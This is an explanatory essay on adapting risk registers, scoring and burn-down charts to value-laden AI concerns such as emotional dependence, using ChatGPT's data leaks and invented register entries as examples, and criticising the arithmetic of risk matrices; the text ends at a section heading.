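# Tracking unresolved ethical risks in AI development with risk registers, burn-down charts and risk acceptance

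## How engineers record, reduce and accept risks

Risk management is the practice of listing what could go wrong in a project, judging how likely and how serious each risk is, and deciding what to do about it. Engineers do much of this with three tools. A risk register is a maintained list of a project's risks, each with an owner, a score, planned actions and a status. A risk burn-down chart plots those scores over time, often against a planned decline. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by an authorised person to proceed with the risk that remains. These tools were developed to manage accidents, missed deadlines and overspent budgets. AI developers also face other kinds of concerns, such as whether a chatbot treats groups of users unfairly, manipulates people or makes them emotionally dependent on it. People disagree about what would settle such concerns.

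The safety half of the practice comes from the American missile and space programmes. Engineers first developed the fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, for complex projects such as the Minuteman missile, according to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013). NASA took up system safety after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967. Its Houston centre then put all safety work under a single office and introduced formal, documented hazard analysis, according to Rice's *Apollo Experience Report*. The US military's general standard for such work, MIL-STD-882, was first issued in July 1969, according to Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 › Historical Revision Information*. Project managers had a separate tradition, more concerned with schedule and cost. The *Systems Engineering Guide* (2013) from MITRE, a non-profit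 that runs research centres for the US government, places present-day risk management where the jobs of systems engineer and project manager overlap.

### From discovery to a register entry

A leak of one user's data to another is an ordinary technical risk, and ChatGPT had one on 20 March 2023. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains how it happened. The company's servers kept user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, and many requests shared the same pool of connections to it. If someone cancelled a request after the server had sent it but before the server had collected the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. This usually caused an error message. Occasionally the leftover reply was the right type of data for the next request, and one user saw another's chat titles or, on the subscription page, another's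 name, email address and the last four digits of a credit card. The bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

Suppose another team working on a similar assistant finds the same fault in testing, before release. It starts by separating the hazard from the harm. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, in this case a shared connection that can hold someone's leftover data. The harm is a stranger reading that data. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), an edition of MIL-STD-882, defines a hazard more narrowly, as a condition that could lead to death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. A leaked conversation is none of these, and would count at most as a monetary loss, because the department includes known fines in that category. Software teams use "hazard" for conditions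 that could lead to a wider range of harms.

The team then writes an entry for the risk. The Department of Defense's *RIO Management Guide for Defense Acquisition Programs* (2023), a manual on risks, issues and opportunities for people who run weapons projects, offers an "if–then" format as one way to word it. The team might write, "If a cancelled request leaves data in a shared connection, then another user may see it." The department wants the statement to include the possible event, its consequence and, if known, its cause, but no proposed solution. Staff and specialists analyse this candidate risk and take it to a risk management board, which can approve it, reject it, ask for more information, or return it to managers or engineers to fix as part of their normal work.

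An approved risk goes into the register. In the department's sample entry, the risk is that too many serious software defects will delay an operational test. The entry lists a named owner, a likelihood of 3, a consequence of 4, and a plan to keep enough software engineers to fix the defects. Staff identified the risk in August 2015, and it was approved in January 2016, with closure planned for a month later. The target is to reduce the likelihood to 1, with the consequence still at 4.

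Safety engineers keep a hazard log, a register of a system's hazards and the evidence for each decision, throughout the system's life. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), the log shows "what decisions were taken, when and why". It also supplies the main material for the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Ownership differs slightly from that in a project register because one hazard may need several controls, such as a design change, a training course and a rule for users. The ministry gives each control an owner, and the person with overall authority for the project owns the hazard as a whole.

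### Scoring, mitigating and scoring again

Likelihood is the estimated chance that the event will happen, and severity is how bad the result would be. Teams commonly rate each from 1 to 5. On the Department of Defense guide's typical scale, a likelihood of 1 covers chances up to 20%, a 3 covers those from 40% to 60%, and a 5 anything above 80%. The guide's word for severity is consequence, and it measures consequence in cost, delay and lost performance, with the worst of the three ratings standing for the whole. The risk score is likelihood multiplied by severity, so it runs from 1 to 25. (The department itself reads the pair of ratings off a coloured grid as low, moderate or high, and what one may do with the multiplied numbers is a subject in itself.)

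The owner of the leak can now accept the risk, avoid it, transfer it or control it. Avoiding it would mean building the assistant without a shared cache. Transferring it means moving the entry to another team, document or process, and the natural recipient here would be the maintainers of the faulty open-source library. OpenAI sent those maintainers a patch in 2023. But a team that hands over the repair is still accountable to its own users, and the department's guide warns that transfer does not end all responsibility. The guide also calls transfer the hardest option to carry out, because someone outside the team has to agree to take on the risk.

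Control means lowering a risk's likelihood or severity, and the Department of Defense standard ranks the ways of doing so. The best is a design that removes the hazard, followed by a design change that reduces the risk, an added device that interrupts the accident, a warning system, and finally signs, procedures and training. Most of the ranking applies to the leak. A separate store for each user would remove the hazard. A check that every reply belongs to the user who asked for it would interrupt the accident, and an alarm on mismatched replies would warn the staff. OpenAI added such a check after its outage and improved its logging so that it could detect a recurrence.

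All these measures are called mitigation, and the team scores the risk again after each one. Here is a possible history for the entry, with invented figures.

| Stage | Likelihood | Severity | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| The patched library passes a test with thousands of cancelled requests | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| The server rejects any reply that belongs to another user | 1 | 4 | 4 |
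| Payment details no longer pass through the shared cache | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The first two measures make a leak less likely, but only the last reduces its severity for a person whose card details a stranger sees.

Plotting the right-hand column against the calendar gives a risk burn-down chart for a single risk. The Department of Defense asks for a burn-down plan for every high or moderate risk, and each planned activity needs an objective, measurable outcome. According to the department's guide, meetings and "performing a test" do not count as reducing a risk, but a test that meets every performance threshold does if the user approves the results.

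Software teams more often chart the whole project's risk as a single line. Mountain Goat Software's *Managing Risk on Agile Projects with the Risk Burndown Chart* credits the idea to John Brothers, who published it in *The Agile Times* in 2004. The team multiplies each risk's estimated probability by its estimated loss, usually measured as time lost from the schedule, and adds up the results for its ten largest risks. If the total falls too slowly, the team sets aside time for mitigation in its next round of work. The Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional body, recommends such charts to senior managers for following the trend, though PMI (2022) cautions that one team's scores are not comparable with another's.

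### Closing or accepting what remains

The leak's risk score is now 3. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigation, and somebody has to decide what to do with it.

The team could close the entry, marking it as needing no further action. NASA's *Guidelines for Risk Management* (2017) allows closure when a risk no longer exists or is no longer cost-effective to track. Under the Department of Defense standard, engineers may use the probability level "Eliminated" only when the hazard is gone. Adding training, warnings or protective equipment is not enough. By that measure the team has not eliminated the leak, because the connections are still shared. It could do so by rebuilding the store. Otherwise, it might close the entry by arguing that a score of 3 is too low to be worth anyone's attention.

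Alternatively, a manager with the right authority can accept the risk by reviewing the entry and the evidence and signing a record that the product may go ahead with the residual risk. The standard requires this signature before the system exposes people to a known hazard, and the level of the risk determines how senior the signatory must be. NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) makes one named individual, not a committee, accountable for each acceptance. The Department of Defense guide has programmes keep tracking an accepted risk, often as a "Watch Item", in case it becomes more likely or its consequences get worse.

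Closed entries remain on record too. The UK Ministry of Defence tells its project teams to mark hazards as closed, with a justification, and never to delete them, while the American guide calls for periodic reviews in case a closed risk has returned. A later flaw in ChatGPT is a reason to keep looking for new hazards as well. In October 2026 outside researchers found that opening a public link to a shared conversation could expose all of a user's private chats to an attacker. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the researchers reported the flaw on 18 October, OpenAI raised its status to critical on 21 October, and a full fix was in place on 26 October. The harm resembled that of 2023, but it came from a new hazard, a maths-keyboard component that let attackers run their own code on the site. Correctly closing the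 entry on the cache would not have protected against it.

### Value-laden concerns

This cycle involves value judgements throughout, even for missiles. The severity table in the Department of Defense standard puts a death and a loss of ten million dollars in the same top category. This moral judgement is debatable, but engineers don't have to debate it when they fill in an entry, because the department settled it in advance. The data leak raises hardly any moral disagreement, since nobody on the team thinks strangers should see each other's payment details, so the team can focus on how to prevent it.

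A concern is value-laden if its description, weight or resolution depends on a contested value judgement. People may disagree about what to write after the "then" in the risk statement, how severe to rate the risk, or when the owner may close the entry. NASA defines risk as the potential to fall short of explicitly stated objectives, but with a value-laden concern, people often disagree about what the objectives should be. It helps to distinguish three kinds of value-laden concern.

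The first is a measurable harm whose acceptable level is in dispute. For example, a voice assistant might mishear 5% of the words spoken by speakers of the standard dialect and 9% of those spoken by speakers of a regional one. Everybody on the team accepts the figures and agrees that the gap is bad. One member wants to eliminate it before release. Another would accept a gap smaller than those of competing products, and a third objects that the easiest way to equalize the figures is to make the assistant worse for speakers of the standard dialect. Further testing would make the two percentages more precise but would not resolve the disagreement.

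The conflict between privacy and monitoring for misuse is a conflict between values. A company that scans conversations can catch a user who is planning a fraud, but its software or staff must also examine what everyone else wrote in confidence, so more scanning reduces the risk of misuse while increasing the risk to privacy. Safety engineers know the technical version of this problem, and the military standard warns that a measure optimised for one discipline may create hazards in another. With scanning, however, two people can agree on every fact about the scanner, including its error rate, and still want different amounts of scanning because one of them cares more about privacy.

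In other cases people disagree about whether there is a harm at all, and the clearest example is the welfare of AI systems. Some people think an AI system might have experiences that go well or badly for it, while others think it has no experiences. A sceptic reading an entry that began "if this training method causes the model distress" would find nothing to rate, while a reader who took the possibility seriously might rate it very high. The leak is different because the team can count the misdirected replies.

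Many concerns are partly measurable and partly disputed. Emotional dependence on a chatbot can be measured in part by hours of use or friends no longer seen. But people disagree about the harm, since some observers would call the same behavior company, and any limit on use means weighing the user's protection against their freedom to choose.

AI companies already write safety cases and publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. These documents could also record concerns such as a dialect gap, a trade-off between privacy and monitoring, or the welfare of a model. Which steps of the engineers' cycle still work for such entries? When an entry does not fit, does anyone resolve it, or do they move it to another document, give it a label such as "closed", or drop it from the record?

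## Writing a value-laden concern as a register entry

Suppose the team behind a chatbot assistant worries that some lonely users are coming to rely on it too much, and someone writes in the risk register, "Assistant may encourage emotional dependence. Owner: product team." This entry would be hard to act on. A reader can't tell which behaviour of the assistant is the problem, whom it affects or what would count as dependence, and no single person is accountable for it. Two colleagues who disagree about whether there is a problem at all could both approve the entry.

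The team that found the data leak could write a brief entry because everyone agreed on the harm. A team recording emotional dependence has to fill in the usual fields more carefully and add some that ordinary registers lack.

### What goes into the usual fields

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a register for developers of the most capable AI models, with six fields: the risk's owner, its level before and after mitigation, its key risk indicators, the state of the mitigations, a mapping between indicators and mitigations, and an action plan. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the risk, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator is a similar proxy for the strength of a safeguard. The mapping links the two kinds of indicator in advance. In the paper's invented example, a score of 60% on the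 hacking test Cybench triggers a set level of computer security, meant to keep the yearly chance of about $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Campos and colleagues admit that such links are still hard to establish, even for hacking.

Each entry should have one owner. The owner of the data leak entry could arrange the fix and check that it worked. The owner of the dependence entry can commission a study or press engineers to change the assistant's behaviour, but has no special right to decide how much a user's independence matters. They may also have a stake in the answer, for example if their bonus rises with hours of use. Campos and colleagues want companies to separate the managers who decide about risks from the people who advise and challenge them. A value-laden entry needs a similar separation, with one named person doing the work and another settling the value question.

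The levels before and after mitigation are harder to fill in, because people can't rate how bad dependence is until they agree on what is bad about it. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) lists social isolation among the impacts that teams can't quantify, and leaves its score to the judgement of stakeholders and experts. Campos and colleagues partly avoid this problem by allowing developers to describe a harmful scenario in words and put a number only on its probability when severity is hard to measure. For dependence, the limit might be that no more than 1% of weekly users try to cut down and fail. People can agree on what this limit describes even if they disagree about how bad that outcome is, but someone still has to choose the 1%. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should in principle set such limits through democratic processes, and that AI companies now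 set them tacitly through their choice of safeguards.

The choice of indicators can also prejudge the dispute. A contented user who talks to the assistant every evening counts as harmed if the team tracks hours of use, but not if it tracks failed attempts to cut down. A good entry therefore gives the reason for each indicator. The team also has to collect the data from users over weeks or months, whereas AI companies mostly tie their safeguards to a model's capabilities, which they can test before release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds this capability-based approach a poor fit for risks that a model's performance doesn't reveal, such as those to fundamental rights.

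The mapping and the action plan are easier to adapt. For the mapping, the team must write down in advance what it will do if an indicator crosses a threshold. In the action plan, the Department of Defense's rule that meetings don't reduce a risk needs changing, because a meeting may be the only place where people can settle a dispute about values. The plan should name the decision the meeting has to produce.

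Ziosi and colleagues add that a register should record the scope and assumptions under which the team identified each risk, the method it used and every change of version, which would let an outsider trace an entry's history. Old versions are important for a value-laden concern because its wording is easy to soften. If a team changes "emotional dependence" to "overuse" in March and "high engagement" in June, the concern has almost disappeared from the register without anyone resolving it.

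Campos and colleagues would allow a developer to exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and only with a written justification. A manager therefore couldn't leave out the welfare of AI systems just because he finds the idea absurd. The test is awkward for disputes that science can't settle, but it does require anyone who wants to remove an entry to explain why.

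### Who decides, who gains and who is exposed

Even a register designed for ethics can leave out the risk to people. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) describes the Ethical AI Risk Matrix, which Australia's defence science agency proposed for its projects. The matrix has fields for the activity, ethical topic, planned actions, timeline, outcomes, responsible party and status. But the team estimates the risk to the project's objectives if nobody addresses the issue, and a product could meet all its objectives while making its users lonelier.

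*Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) defines an ethical risk as the possibility that someone connected to an AI system fails in an ethical responsibility towards someone else. This definition covers wrongs as well as harms. A driver who speeds recklessly through a town and hits nobody has done wrong without doing harm. Similarly, an assistant's message written to make a user feel guilty about leaving may wrong the user even if he ignores it, and a team that counted only injuries or complaints would miss that wrong.

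Douglas and colleagues then sort the people around a risk into those who decide about it, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it. A robotaxi company decides about risks that its passengers both benefit from and bear, a relationship they call paternalistic. If the decider benefits while someone else bears the risk, the risk is a negative externality, and the decider has less reason to be careful. The decider can also bear a risk for someone else's benefit, as Microsoft did when it promised to pay the legal costs of customers whose work with its AI tools turned out to infringe copyright. A regulator may decide who benefits and who bears the risk without doing either.

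People who depend on someone else's decisions are vulnerable to domination, which in this tradition of political thought means being subject to power that no effective, commonly known rules constrain. Robotaxi passengers choose to ride, and the company must answer to them, but pedestrians on the same street never chose to be around robotaxis and can do little about them except campaign for a ban. Douglas and colleagues argue that laws and the decision-maker's own obligations can keep dependence from becoming domination.

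On this account, the register could have five more fields: who decides, who gains, who is exposed to the risk, what the decider owes them, and how they can challenge the decision. For the assistant, the company decides and earns subscription revenue. Users gain companionship and bear the risk. A user's husband or friends may lose time with her and gain nothing. The relationship between company and user looks paternalistic, except that the company profits from the behaviour that worries its staff. A user can always leave, but the worry is that leaving gets harder, which weakens any appeal to her consent.

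These fields can also expose a bad mitigation. One of the many measures the UK government toolkit suggests for an inaccurate AI system is telling end users that they rely on its outputs at their own risk, which the toolkit classes as transferring the risk. With the roles written down, a reviewer would notice that the risk has moved to the people with the least say over it.

The fields don't show what the company owes its users. Two colleagues might fill them in identically and still disagree about whether a company should protect adults from their own choices. The account is also philosophical. Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with robotaxis and AI-designed surgical tools, but report no trial with an engineering team.

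### From values to requirements in IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000-2021 is a standard for addressing ethical concerns during system design, published by the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains the method. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the standard's working group and Winkler was a member, so they know the method well but aren't neutral.

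The process begins with a rough description of how the system will operate. A specialist called a Value Lead then brings together the project team and a broad group of stakeholders to consider three questions, each from a different school of moral philosophy:

- If the system were in wide use, which human, social, economic or other values would it affect, for better or worse? (utilitarianism)
- If it were in wide use, what would it do to the character of the people it affects in the long run? (virtue ethics)
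- Which principles or values at stake does the team think society must preserve? (duty ethics)

If the local culture has another ethical tradition, the team adds a question from it. The question about character suits emotional dependence especially well, because someone may enjoy every conversation with an assistant and still become less able to tolerate friends who are tired or disagree with them.

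Spiekermann and Winkler don't want teams to start from a ready-made list of principles. They describe students in Vienna who analysed a location-tracking system for older customers of a fashion shop. One group had read a list that included privacy, and named privacy as the most important issue. Another group hadn't read the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, and found that customers most wanted help from the staff. The example is suggestive, but the groups differed in two ways, so the visit may explain the result as well as the list does.

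Next, the team sorts the answers into core values, such as privacy, and the more specific qualities that support or undermine each one, such as informed consent. Stakeholders rarely think of everything, so the team draws on law and philosophy to fill the gaps.

Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values by seven criteria. For instance, stakeholders must agree that the system is good for society, the organisation mustn't use people merely as a means, and its leaders must be able to take responsibility for the ranking under their own principles. Existing ethical guidelines also count, so privacy may rank above helpfulness in the shop, regardless of what its customers said.

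Each pairing of a core value with a quality becomes an ethical value requirement, which may be technical or organisational. In the shop, one organisational requirement is to hire enough staff to answer customers' calls for help. For each technical requirement, engineers look for threats that could prevent the system from meeting it and design a control against each one. If the stakes are high, they also estimate each threat's likelihood and damage and record the residual risk. A Value Register records the numbered steps from the value to the control, and the organisation can later add whether the value materialised in use.

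A chain for the assistant might start with autonomy as the core value and the freedom to leave as one of its qualities. The requirement is that the assistant lets a user end a conversation at the first attempt and doesn't express hurt. A threat is that training on users' ratings rewards clingy replies. The control is to test the assistant's replies to several thousand goodbyes before each release.

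Most of the disagreement surfaces when the values are ranked. Spiekermann and Winkler write that the method doesn't treat values as trade-offs or pit them against each other, but a ranking only puts values in order, without setting amounts. A company that ranks privacy above preventing misuse still doesn't know how many conversations to scan. After the ranking, the engineers' remaining worry is that the system might fail a requirement, and the views of whoever lost the argument can easily be forgotten. The Value Register has room for the reasons behind each decision, and a team should record the dissent there too.

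The reported results are encouraging, but the figures count the concerns people found and don't show how many the companies resolved. In three case studies, stakeholders came up with an average of 16 to 19 values each. For a Viennese telemedicine start-up, innovation-management students found 54 ways in which the platform could violate a value and 63 values that it could promote. Spiekermann and Winkler report that the method detected ten times as many value harms as ordinary methods. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told Spiekermann that the method would change 80–85% of how one designs a system, and that he would "definitely use it again". Managers at the telemedicine company, which had already fixed its business purpose, were less willing to change course. The method can also require reworking a system's architecture and dropping suppliers who won't open up their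 systems.

### Are ethical principles too abstract?

Critics object that principles such as fairness or autonomy are too vague to guide an engineer. Blanchard and colleagues cite one critic who calls such principles "meaningless" and "toothless". They also cite a 2018 experiment in which reading a code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to how software students and professional developers answered questions about decisions. If reading a code changes so little, copying its principles into a register is unlikely to do more.

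Proponents of value-based engineering reply that the critics have skipped the steps between a value and a requirement. Nobody can build "privacy" directly, but Spiekermann and Winkler turn it into informed consent, and then into a requirement that a user can easily consent based on information that is instantly accessible and understandable to laypeople. An engineer can test this with a sample of laypeople. The goodbye test provides a similar check for autonomy.

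This answers the charge of vagueness fairly well, but it doesn't answer another difficulty that Blanchard and colleagues raise themselves. Principles conflict in particular cases, and the principles alone don't determine the right balance. They also point out that choosing a metric is a moral choice, and that a team that uses only numbers is likely to comply superficially. Somebody has to decide, for example, which laypeople to test and how many of them must understand. The assistant might pass every goodbye test while its users become more attached to it. A requirement can make part of a concern testable, but meeting it doesn't settle the whole concern, so the team shouldn't close the entry just because the test passes.

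### The entry rewritten

Here is the entry on emotional dependence again, with the missing information added. All the details are invented. The assistant now has a "companion mode" that messages people who haven't opened the app for a day.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | If the assistant tells absent users that it missed them, then some who live alone may see friends less and find it hard to stop using it. |
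| Scope and assumptions | Adults using companion mode. We assume that losing touch with friends is a harm even if the user is content; the head of product disputes this. |
| How we found it | 41 messages to customer support between January and March |
| Value at stake | Users' freedom to run their own social lives, against the comfort that the messages give them |
| Who decides, gains and is exposed | The company decides and earns subscriptions. Users gain companionship and bear the risk. Friends and families bear some of it and gain nothing. |
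| What we owe them | An obvious switch to turn the messages off, and a reply within 30 days to any user or relative who objects |
| Disagreement | The head of product thinks adults may choose their own company, and that some would otherwise have none. The staff psychologist thinks the messages exploit loneliness, which is wrong even if nobody comes to harm. |
| Evidence that would change minds | An eight-week trial in which a random half of volunteers get no such messages. If those who get them see friends less, or fail more often to cut down, the head of product will drop the messages. If not, the psychologist will withdraw the claim of harm, but not the objection to exploiting loneliness. |
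| Owner and decider | The head of user research runs the trial. The safety director, whose pay doesn't depend on usage, decides about the messages. |
| Action plan | No such messages to new users for now. Trial results by 30 June. Decision by 31 July, after a hearing with users. |
| Condition for closing | The trial is complete, and the safety director has signed a decision with reasons and any dissent. Fewer complaints, or a move to another team, will not close the entry. We reopen it if companion mode becomes available to under-18s. |

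The row on evidence is the most useful part of the entry. Each side has to commit to a result before seeing the data, so neither can dismiss an unwelcome finding afterwards. The row also separates the psychologist's factual claim that the messages make people lose friends, which a trial can settle, from the moral claim that they exploit loneliness, which it can't. If the entry waited for evidence on the moral claim, it would stay open forever, so the closing condition calls for a decision by a named person on a set date.

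The psychologist may still think the decision is wrong. Closing the entry then means that the company has made a decision and can explain it, and that a later reader can find the objection.

An entry like this might take an afternoon to write, and the trial would take months. A team with 200 risks couldn't do this for all of them, and the data leak doesn't need it. The long form makes sense only for entries where informed colleagues disagree about values as well as facts.

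### What AI teams write down in practice

Companies record ethical concerns more often than they used to. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviews 161 studies of the people who do this work. Many studies from 2018 to 2022 found that documentation was often missing or piecemeal, while more recent ones describe standard procedures and specialist staff. Some teams keep internal databases of failures that users report, and some employees' performance targets now include good documentation. The review also describes the "Ethical User Story", a method for collecting first-hand accounts of how people have used an AI system. These accounts would be a good source for the row on those exposed.

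The remaining obstacles closely match the fields of a register. It is often unclear who owns the documentation, standards differ between teams, and few teams connect their documents to other governance tools. Models change so fast that the records fall out of date. Practitioners also fear that writing things down will become a thoughtless compliance exercise. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give such work a lower priority than other AI development. Companies usually hear from users late and indirectly, after settling the main features, so a team may well be guessing when it writes down what users value. It may guess poorly, since a survey in the review found that AI practitioners ranked values differently from the general public.

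Most of the studies rely on interviews. Only three systematically observed people at work, and only nine included participants from Asia. The improvement since 2022 is therefore mainly in what Western practitioners tell researchers.

A well-designed process can still produce empty entries. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), where RAI means "responsible AI", studied an organisation that already had structured governance. Staff outside the governance team mostly saw the process as extra paperwork. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns after several project meetings, the data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". Some staff seem to have thought that such concerns arise only where gender or race is involved, and so overlooked privacy and safety. More fields wouldn't have helped that data scientist,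 who had nothing to put in them, but a colleague whose job was to ask follow-up questions might have.

Ethical concerns also seem to play a small part when companies drop a project before release. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, collected 17 cases from practitioners in which a team had abandoned an AI system or, in the practitioner's view, should have. Ethical concerns were a factor in only three cases, and technical and data problems in 14. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 abandonments in a public database of AI controversies, but such databases mostly cover released products that caused an outcry. Chappidi and Singh's survey had only 28 respondents, and most of those who described a case reported no formal process for deciding whether to build.

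Chappidi and Singh found that abandoned systems often come back, and they recommend that teams write down the conditions for reviving one. The recorded reason for abandoning a system matters when someone considers reviving it. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, had raised concerns about misinformation, but when Stanford abandoned it, a spokesperson's public statement mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. Anyone who later had the money to maintain Alpaca could read that statement and see no reason not to revive it.

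## Scoring concerns and plotting their decline

Many teams report a single line on a chart because senior managers will not read 200 register entries every month. If the line falls, the project seems to be getting safer. Calculating the line takes only multiplication and addition, and this arithmetic is sound for some risks.

### How teams draw the chart

Mike Cohn, the software trainer behind Mountain Goat Software, recommends plotting the sum of a project's expected delays, in days, over time. InfoQ's *Visual risk management* (2010) gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of causing a 15-day delay, which adds 3 days to the total. The team can add these numbers because a day lost to one risk is as long as a day lost to another. If the delays don't overlap, the sum is the average delay the team should expect.

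Cohn's limit of ten risks saves work, and the eleventh risk to a schedule is rarely important. But the line on the chart leaves out a risk ranked eleventh, however long it stays there. When a team discovers a large new risk, the old number ten also drops off the chart, even if the team has done nothing about it.

The Department of Defense guide describes how to chart a single risk in a large engineering programme. The team puts its mitigation activities in order, gives each one a start and finish date, and assigns the likelihood and consequence expected to remain after it. The planned score falls in steps, one per activity, and the team plots the actual score beside it.

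*A Quantitative Method for Risk Tracking and EAC Management* (Grodzki, 2022) works through a hypothetical case from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose equipment may be too weak to test a new component. The risk score starts at 0.72, a probability of 0.9 times an impact of 0.8, and five planned steps would lower it to 0.56, 0.40, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.04. By June 2022 the team has finished two steps. The third, buying a hydraulic pump, has slipped from October 2022 to June 2023, and the fourth is unfunded. A manager can see this progress and delay on the stepped chart, but not in a single total for the project.

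The planned 94% fall in the score doesn't mean that 94% of the problem will be gone. The estimated cost if the risk comes true falls only from $7 million to $5 million, and the last step passes the cost risk to another team.

### A register that looks 58% better

Here is a five-entry register for the assistant, with invented figures. The monitoring outage is a failure of the software that checks for misuse, and the last entry is the worry that the assistant nudges users towards particular political opinions.

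| Entry | Score at the start | Score six months later | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 4 × 5 = 20 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Server now checks who owns each reply |
| Unnoticed monitoring outage | 3 × 4 = 12 | 1 × 4 = 4 | Engineers added a second alarm |
| Dialect quality gap | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 × 3 = 6 | More training on regional speech |
| Emotional dependence | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 4 = 12 | Trial still running |
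| Steering of political views | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | Transferred to the policy team |
| Total | 64 | 27 | |

The chart shows a fall of 58%. But 8 of the 37 points disappeared because the team moved an entry to somebody else's list. If the entry keeps its 8 points until the policy team does something about it, the total is 35 and the fall is 45%. (Whether anybody looks after such entries once they have moved is a question for the hazard logs.)

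Most of the improvement is in the two technical entries, which fall 72%, from 32 to 9. The three value-laden entries also start at 32. They seem to fall by 44% if the transferred entry counts as zero, but by only 19% if it keeps its score, and all of that 19% comes from the dialect gap. Nobody on the team has falsified a number, but a manager who saw only the 58% would not know that one of the three value-laden concerns had improved, one had not changed and one had left the register.

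### Why the scores don't add up

Cohn's total is a number of days, but the 64 in the table has no unit. Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal, which means they rank things without showing how far apart they are. Finishing places in a race work the same way, since the runner in second place may be a second or a minute behind the winner.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, argues that the numbers are only placeholders for labels. Multiplying 3 by 3 looks reasonable, even though multiplying "likely" by "moderate" makes no sense. The Department of Defense guide also calls its ratings ordinal, and warns against fractional ratings such as 2.4 because they suggest more precision than the assessment has. On the guide's likelihood scale, a drop from 4 to 1 represents a sevenfold reduction in likelihood, from about 70% to about 10%, but the risk score falls only fourfold.

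Severity is harder still, because there may be no percentages behind the labels. One could just as well number the five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Krisper lists this among the common alternatives, and Grodzki's impact scale also doubles at each level. Rescoring the register with these severities breaks the tie between the dialect gap and emotional dependence, which now score 4 × 4 = 16 and 3 × 8 = 24. The dialect gap previously led political steering 12 to 8, but the two now tie at 16.

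Renumbering the severity levels also changes the trend. With the transferred entry kept in, the whole register's score falls by 50% instead of 45%, while the score for the value-laden entries falls by 14% instead of 19%. The same work by one team therefore gives two different trends, which undermines PMI's claim that trends in risk scores are comparable between teams even though the scores aren't. Both numberings put the levels in the same order, and no measurement could show that one of them is right.

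A scale sometimes even ranks two risks in the wrong order. Krisper retells an example of two fuel leaks rated on a matrix from an older edition of the American military's safety standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both are frequent, but each spill from the second leak is bigger, so the matrix rates the second leak high and the first medium. Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

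Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such mistakes are a general problem with risk matrices, which are coloured grids like the one in the Department of Defense guide. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which he calls range compression, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When more frequent risks tend to be less severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless" and lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

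A small example shows how the last result can happen. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A risk is medium if one of the two is high, and low if neither is. Suppose also that frequency and severity always add up to 0.75. A risk with 0.375 on both scales is rated low, and its true size, frequency times severity, is 0.14. A risk with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is rated medium, but its size is 0.065. Under these conditions every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so someone who used the matrix to pick the larger of the two would always be wrong.

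In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested Cox's argument on real data for 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, as the argument requires. The low category contained risks that differed a thousandfold, but the matrix put the real infections in sensible categories. They got a reversal only by generating extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They recommend that managers keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them.

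That seems fair for a coloured grid that a team uses to start a discussion, and Cox asks for caution and an explanation of the judgements inside a matrix. But it doesn't justify the burn-down chart. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard on risk assessment, according to which risks on a matrix "cannot be aggregated" because no particular number of low risks equals a medium one. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) develops a consistent way for forecasters to use a matrix and finds that multiplying certainty by severity is incompatible with it.

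Better design improves risk matrices a little. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?* describes a matrix whose scales grow exponentially and whose cells get larger as the risk increases. The UK used this layout in its 2020 National Risk Register. People who used the matrix answered 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly. There is less evidence for ordinary matrices. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, three researchers who reviewed the use of matrices in the oil industry found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

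### Values with no common scale

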